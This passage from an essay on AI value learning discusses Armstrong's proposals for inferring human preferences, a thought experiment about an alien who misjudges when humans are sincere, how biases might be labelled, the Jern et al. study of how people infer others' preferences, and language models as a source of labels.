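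The values 0.90 and 0.10 need a source. Armstrong admits that we would probably use introspection and our own models of people to choose the trusted conditions. *Normative assumptions* considers training a machine on a labelled database of lies and partial truths, but objects that this "is just asking humans again".

### The dispute over extraction

A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected to the whole proposal, arguing that the assumptions people make about one another are as unidentifiable as their values. Bob's judgements of Alice are also behaviour. When he says that she is being silly, he may believe it, or he may be teasing her or repeating what his friends say. An observer needs assumptions about Bob to infer his assumptions about people from his words, and the impossibility theorem applies to Bob just as it did to Alice.

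Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences, and said he had phrased his claim poorly. But he thought both could be done. He wanted to find "proto-preferences". A proto-preference is a partial mental model of a real or imagined situation, with a label that marks something in it as better or worse. For example, if the commuter imagines getting home ten minutes early and this strikes her as good, the imagined situation and the label "good" together form a proto-preference.

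The commenter asked how anyone could identify proto-preferences when Armstrong's own paper had proved that preferences are unidentifiable. Armstrong replied that the theorem concerns behaviour, whereas his definition relies on the algorithm's internal workings, as in his example of Alice's poker programs. He also makes the normative assumption that properly combined proto-preferences correspond to what the person really prefers.

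This reply is a large concession, because the proposal started from agreement between people, which anyone can observe, and now depends on direct access to their brains. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't identify people's mental models and wouldn't be able to within ten years. Armstrong conceded that he had been "a bit glib" about neuroscience, though he was fairly sure it could establish that people are truthful when they call anchoring a bias. For the time being, he hoped to use the definition to judge easier methods. If a statement is only evidence of a mental model, a machine might work out when to expect lies without a hand-written list of such occasions.

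An observer who scanned Bob's brain would also need some way to tell Bob's own preferences from those he attributes to other people. If Bob suspects that Alice wants to lose, his model of her includes the label "good" for losing, but that label doesn't express his own preference.

One reader of a later post by Armstrong thought that a perfect simulation of his brain must contain his preferences, but came to accept that somebody would still have to specify which part of the simulation "feels like" it has values. Armstrong replied that access to the brain would probably reduce the number of labels needed, because someone could identify one part as a pleasure centre and another as involved in retrieving information.

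### When people judge one another wrongly

The same commenter's worry about attributing the wrong values to someone applies here. Suppose Bob thinks Alice wants money, but would conclude after long reflection that she wants love. A machine that copied his present opinion would copy his mistake. The commenter rejected any AI design that acted on such an opinion just because current models implied it, since those models may rest on bad information or incoherent philosophy.

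Another participant suggested extracting Bob's *method* of inferring preferences and running it for longer than he ever would. The method would eventually reach the conclusion about love, whatever he thinks now. This seems a good answer if Bob is wrong because he hasn't thought for long enough, but thinking for longer may not help if he is wrong because he assumes that everyone who plays cards wants money.

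Armstrong shares the fear that a machine could lock in people's current preferences and prevent moral improvement. To avoid this, he would combine a person's proto-preferences in a way that respects her preferences about her own preferences, as well as general wishes such as wanting everyone to live happy, worthwhile lives. He would keep even the proto-preferences she would normally overrule, at a very low weight, because he distrusts any process that routinely discards preferences.

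The commenter then asked how a machine could use a person's mental models without sharing their limits. The models describe the world from her point of view, so if she is wrong about engineering, a machine that copies them will be wrong too. Armstrong answered with the example of the thought "if someone is drowning, I should help them", in which each term is a rough label for a complex category. Once the machine knows what the terms refer to, it can help her save the drowning person, or save them itself with technology she has never heard of. He expects her preference to be strong in clear cases of drowning and helping, and weaker towards the edges of those categories.

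That deals fairly well with her engineering mistakes, because the thought is about the person in the water, not about ropes or boats. It is a weaker answer to the commenter's worry that a machine will apply her models to strange cases by searching through more actions than she would. Suppose her idea of "help" leads her to badly overrate one plan in 10,000. If she considers ten plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that they include an overrated one. A machine that searches a million plans will find about a hundred overrated ones, and if it chooses the plan with the highest rating, it may well choose one of those.

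Despite these objections, the commenter said this seemed the most promising approach to learning values. Someone else in the thread doubted whether there is a list of assumptions to extract, since people probably understand each other by simulation, using their own minds as the model. Their only assumption would then be that other humans are human, which is of little use to a machine that has no human mind to use as a model.

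### An alien who studies people

In a later post Armstrong tells a story about an alien who studies humans without that assumption. The story reverses the roles in his earlier suggestion that an alien "theory of mind" might be unlearnable. Rohin Shah, who ran the maze experiments, had doubted that a very intelligent learner would fail. Armstrong separates the strong claim that such a learner would fail even with unlimited time and perfect rationality from the weaker claim that it would fail in any reasonable time.

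The alien notices that people talk differently in public than in private, and differently when emotional than when calm. Her own species is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, so she assumes the same of us. Human behaviour seems to support her assumption, because people who praise the powerful in public and mock them in private also go out of their way to serve them, which matches the praise. She interprets the mockery as a bonding ritual.

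Imagine that the worker tells his whole office, with tears in his eyes, that he loves his job, and later calmly tells a friend that he doesn't. Suppose that the figures for the stage apply to the speech, that those for the computer apply to the chat, and that what he said in one had no influence on what he said in the other. A human observer who starts at even odds then calculates the odds that he likes his job:

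(0.95 / 0.90) × (0.05 / 0.90) ≈ 0.06

She is 94% sure that he dislikes it. The alien uses the same figures the other way round:

(0.95 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.10) = 4.75

She is 83% sure that he likes it.

Our first instinct would be to take her aside and explain, but she would ignore what we said because she thinks private, calm statements carry no weight. She would also agree politely, because she believes that is the custom, so we might not realise for a long time that she hadn't changed her mind.

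So we try to correct her again, this time publicly and emotionally. But other people are shouting other things, and our performance seems odd because we planned it calmly beforehand. She is clever enough to know that her rule has exceptions, so she adds one: emotional public statements of calm private opinions are as insincere as the opinions themselves. Armstrong points out that this is true, since the two are about equally sincere, so she is now harder to correct because she has learned a true fact about people.

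Several readers thought her confidence unwarranted, or at least surprising, because a learner faced with an alien mind should be very unsure of her theory. Armstrong answered that she may predict human behaviour better than humans do, and so have no sign that anything is wrong. Something similar happened in the mazes, where the method that predicted moves best had inferred almost worthless rewards. She can't learn from predictive success which kind of speech expresses what people want, so she would need some other reason to doubt her theory.

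Another proposal was to test her rule on facts that people have a motive to lie about. For instance, she could compare what shopkeepers say about their takings, in public and in private, with their accounts. This experiment looks useful because it requires no opinion about what anyone wants. But there are no similar records of people's desires, so to apply the results to desires, she would have to assume that people who are truthful about money in a given setting are also truthful about their desires there.

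One reader would rather infer a species' preferences from trade and from how it uses its energy. Armstrong replied that an alien might then conclude that we don't want to be rich, since we pass up profits that seem obvious to her. To avoid this mistake, she would have to tell whether we failed to notice an opportunity, didn't care about it, or couldn't plan that far ahead.

The strongest objection to the story came from a reader who denied that people are more sincere when they speak calmly and in private. That didn't match how he understood himself or many people he knew, some of whom use excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back. Armstrong had called the distinction a rough approximation. But if people disagree even about when to believe one another, it is less clear which assumption to give the alien.

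Shah thought a helper can manage without a full account of what someone wants. A human could help an alien by first learning how it thinks, being very cautious until then, and asking it questions. The human would make mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubts that asking avoids the problem. A robot's question about whether it should move six centimetres to the right is usually pointless, but it matters when a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The robot already has to know something about what people care about to know which questions are worth asking.

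### A few labels or a great many

Another response to the story was that the alien would have help working it out. Designers have to give a machine some labelled examples of good and bad, and these would presumably show it which kind of speech to trust.

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts described how such labels might work. On your first day in a factory, a colleague hits the Big Machine and says it was "flooping". This happens several times a day, and you notice that flooping usually comes with a certain noise, a loose belt or a slipped gear. In time you learn the word, though neither of you can classify every case. Aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, then "wants to be accepted", and eventually "wants", without having to fit a reward function to anyone.

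This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the labels are information from outside. The number of labels the aliens would need depends on how they generalise. A new worker hears the noise and sees the belt much as his colleague does, so a dozen cases may be enough for him. A learner with labels for every case could look up the answer without generalising.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a designer labels a few examples: anchoring is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, and they often fail to think of actions they have never seen. From these the machine forms categories of preference, belief and bias that match ours. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for any small set of examples to separate them. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control have little in common with anchoring or with each other, and some biases resemble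 preferences more than they resemble other biases.

*What are biases, anyway?* gives a reason for pessimism. The word "bias" covers objects of different mathematical types, so a formalism that can express one may be unable to express another. For example, anchoring changes a price, a false belief changes a probability, and some feedback loops change what a person wants. Such a feedback loop is a bias in the sense that it departs from perfect rationality.

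An experiment could help decide between the scenarios. Researchers could label anchoring as a bias and taste as a preference, then test the program on hindsight bias and other unlabelled cases on which people agree. Matching people's classifications after a handful of labels would support the optimistic scenario, while the pessimistic one would look more likely if each new kind of bias needed its own labels.

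A commenter on Armstrong's two scenarios thought people's approval could replace some of the labels. A person has the same beliefs and preferences when she acts as when she judges an action, but she may make different errors. Someone who eats the donut may still approve of going to the café. Where a person's actions and approval disagree, the difference must come from a bias in one or the other. The commenter thought this would help somewhat even in the pessimistic scenario, since racial bias, for example, affects what people do differently from what they approve of.

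The method can't detect errors that acts and approval share. The woman at the canteen chooses salad and would also approve of choosing it, because her false belief about soup affects both. When acts and approval differ, the method doesn't show which is biased. If people approve of whatever flatters their self-image, as Byrnes suggests, choosing the donut may sometimes be better evidence of what they prefer. The commenter considered the size of the benefit an empirical question and proposed first measuring how often acts and approval differ enough to change what a machine learns.

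### How people rank the evidence

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether a formula can describe how people infer preferences. For example, if Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich, you might think she loves eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, you might think she just wanted the cookie.

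Their model uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and adds up the values of the items in each option. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choice. In one of their worked examples, each kind of candy is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. The table shows what each choice implies about candy X.

| Bag chosen | Bags rejected | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
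| X and A | X and B | 0.40 |
| X and A | B | 0.45 |
| X | A | 0.51 |
| X | A; B | 0.56 |

The choice in the top row gives no evidence of whether someone wants X, because both bags contained X. Someone who takes X and A may have wanted A, or just more candy. Choosing X alone over two other bags is the best evidence of the four that someone wants X.

In the main experiment, 85 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University each received 47 cards showing someone's choice. About half learned that the items were candies and ordered the cards by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. The others learned that the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body and ordered the cards by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for X. After excluding five outliers, Jern and colleagues compared the average human order with each model's order using rank correlation, which is 1 when two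 orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| How the model orders the choices | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| By the expected value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| By the probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| By how likely the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| By how surprising the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The two versions that use Bayes' rule in full did well, and the two that use only part of it did much worse. Someone whose favourite is X is less likely to pick it from three bags than from two, because she has more chances to pick something else. A model that uses only this probability therefore treats rejecting more bags as weaker evidence, when it should be stronger. A model based only on how surprising a choice is would treat picking one bag out of four as strong evidence of a preference for X, even if all four contain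 X.

The participants also made the assumption about signs that Occam's razor couldn't provide. They knew that the items were candies, and as a group they took choosing X as evidence of liking it, although it wasn't written on the cards that people usually choose what they like. An observer who assumed the anti-greedy planner would have ordered the cards the other way. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants didn't expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly, so the participants seemed to allow for some error as well.

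This is good evidence that one formula can capture the shared assumptions for simple choices. Participants did disagree somewhat, though, especially about shocks. The correlation between one participant's order and the average was 0.90 for candies but only 0.76 for shocks. A further analysis suggested that different groups of participants in the shock condition used different criteria. Suppose one person accepts shocks A and X together when she could have had only B, and another picks X over A or B. The first person's choice probably shows that X doesn't bother her much, and the second's that X bothers her less than A or B would. Which of them tolerates X better depends on whether the question is about how much X bothers each person or about how X compares with the other shocks.

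The task also left out most of what makes real people's preferences hard to infer. Every chooser knew what the bags contained, so participants never had to consider a false belief. Baker and colleagues' model, which infers beliefs, desires and perceptions together, is designed for that harder case. Participants also didn't have to consider temptation, which had divided Evans and colleagues' participants almost evenly over what the walker preferred.

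All of Jern's participants were students at one American university, so their agreement is weak evidence about other cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently suggests that some of the assumptions vary between cultures. A machine trained on one population's judgements might therefore misread another population's preferences, as the alien misread ours, though presumably less badly.

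One forum participant was very optimistic that machines could match people at inferring what others want, but thought this less impressive than it sounds. People make such inferences locally, about things like a lunch or a quarrel, and never try to assign a value to every possible history of the universe. The participant was slightly pessimistic about getting from these local judgements to a reward function that covers everything.

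### Language models as a source of labels

A learner that needs many labels can find them in human writing. If a man in a novel slams the door because his brother has hurt him, the text labels his action with a feeling and a cause. Language models learn from more such sentences than any designer could write. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues that these models come "preloaded" with detailed knowledge of human preferences and values, whereas agents trained from scratch on games would have had to learn what people care about and how they think.

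This is an argument, not experimental evidence, but it weakens the pessimistic scenario. If every kind of bias needs its own labels, text may well contain them, including in many arguments about the rude seller. A model trained on that text could learn that people call anchoring a mistake without processing information as humans do. To check this, researchers could give a model Jern's 47 cards, compare its ordering with the students', and then add choosers who are wrong about what the bags contain.

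Even a perfect match would show only that the model attributes wants the way people do. Smolin and Wilder's results don't settle this either, because they concern a model's own beliefs, not those it attributes to others. A model that can predict people's judgments about what someone wants doesn't necessarily treat those judgments as correct. A designer has to add that step, which is a normative assumption, though it could be stated as briefly as Armstrong's instruction about psychology research.

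The designer would also have to decide which writing to trust. Much of it is public and some of it is emotional, so a model that weighted every sentence equally might lean towards the alien's view of the worker who loves his job. Other writing is sincere but mistaken. If the colleagues of the woman at the canteen see what she eats but don't know what she believes about soup, they will write that she loves salad, and a model that learned from their messages would make the same mistake.
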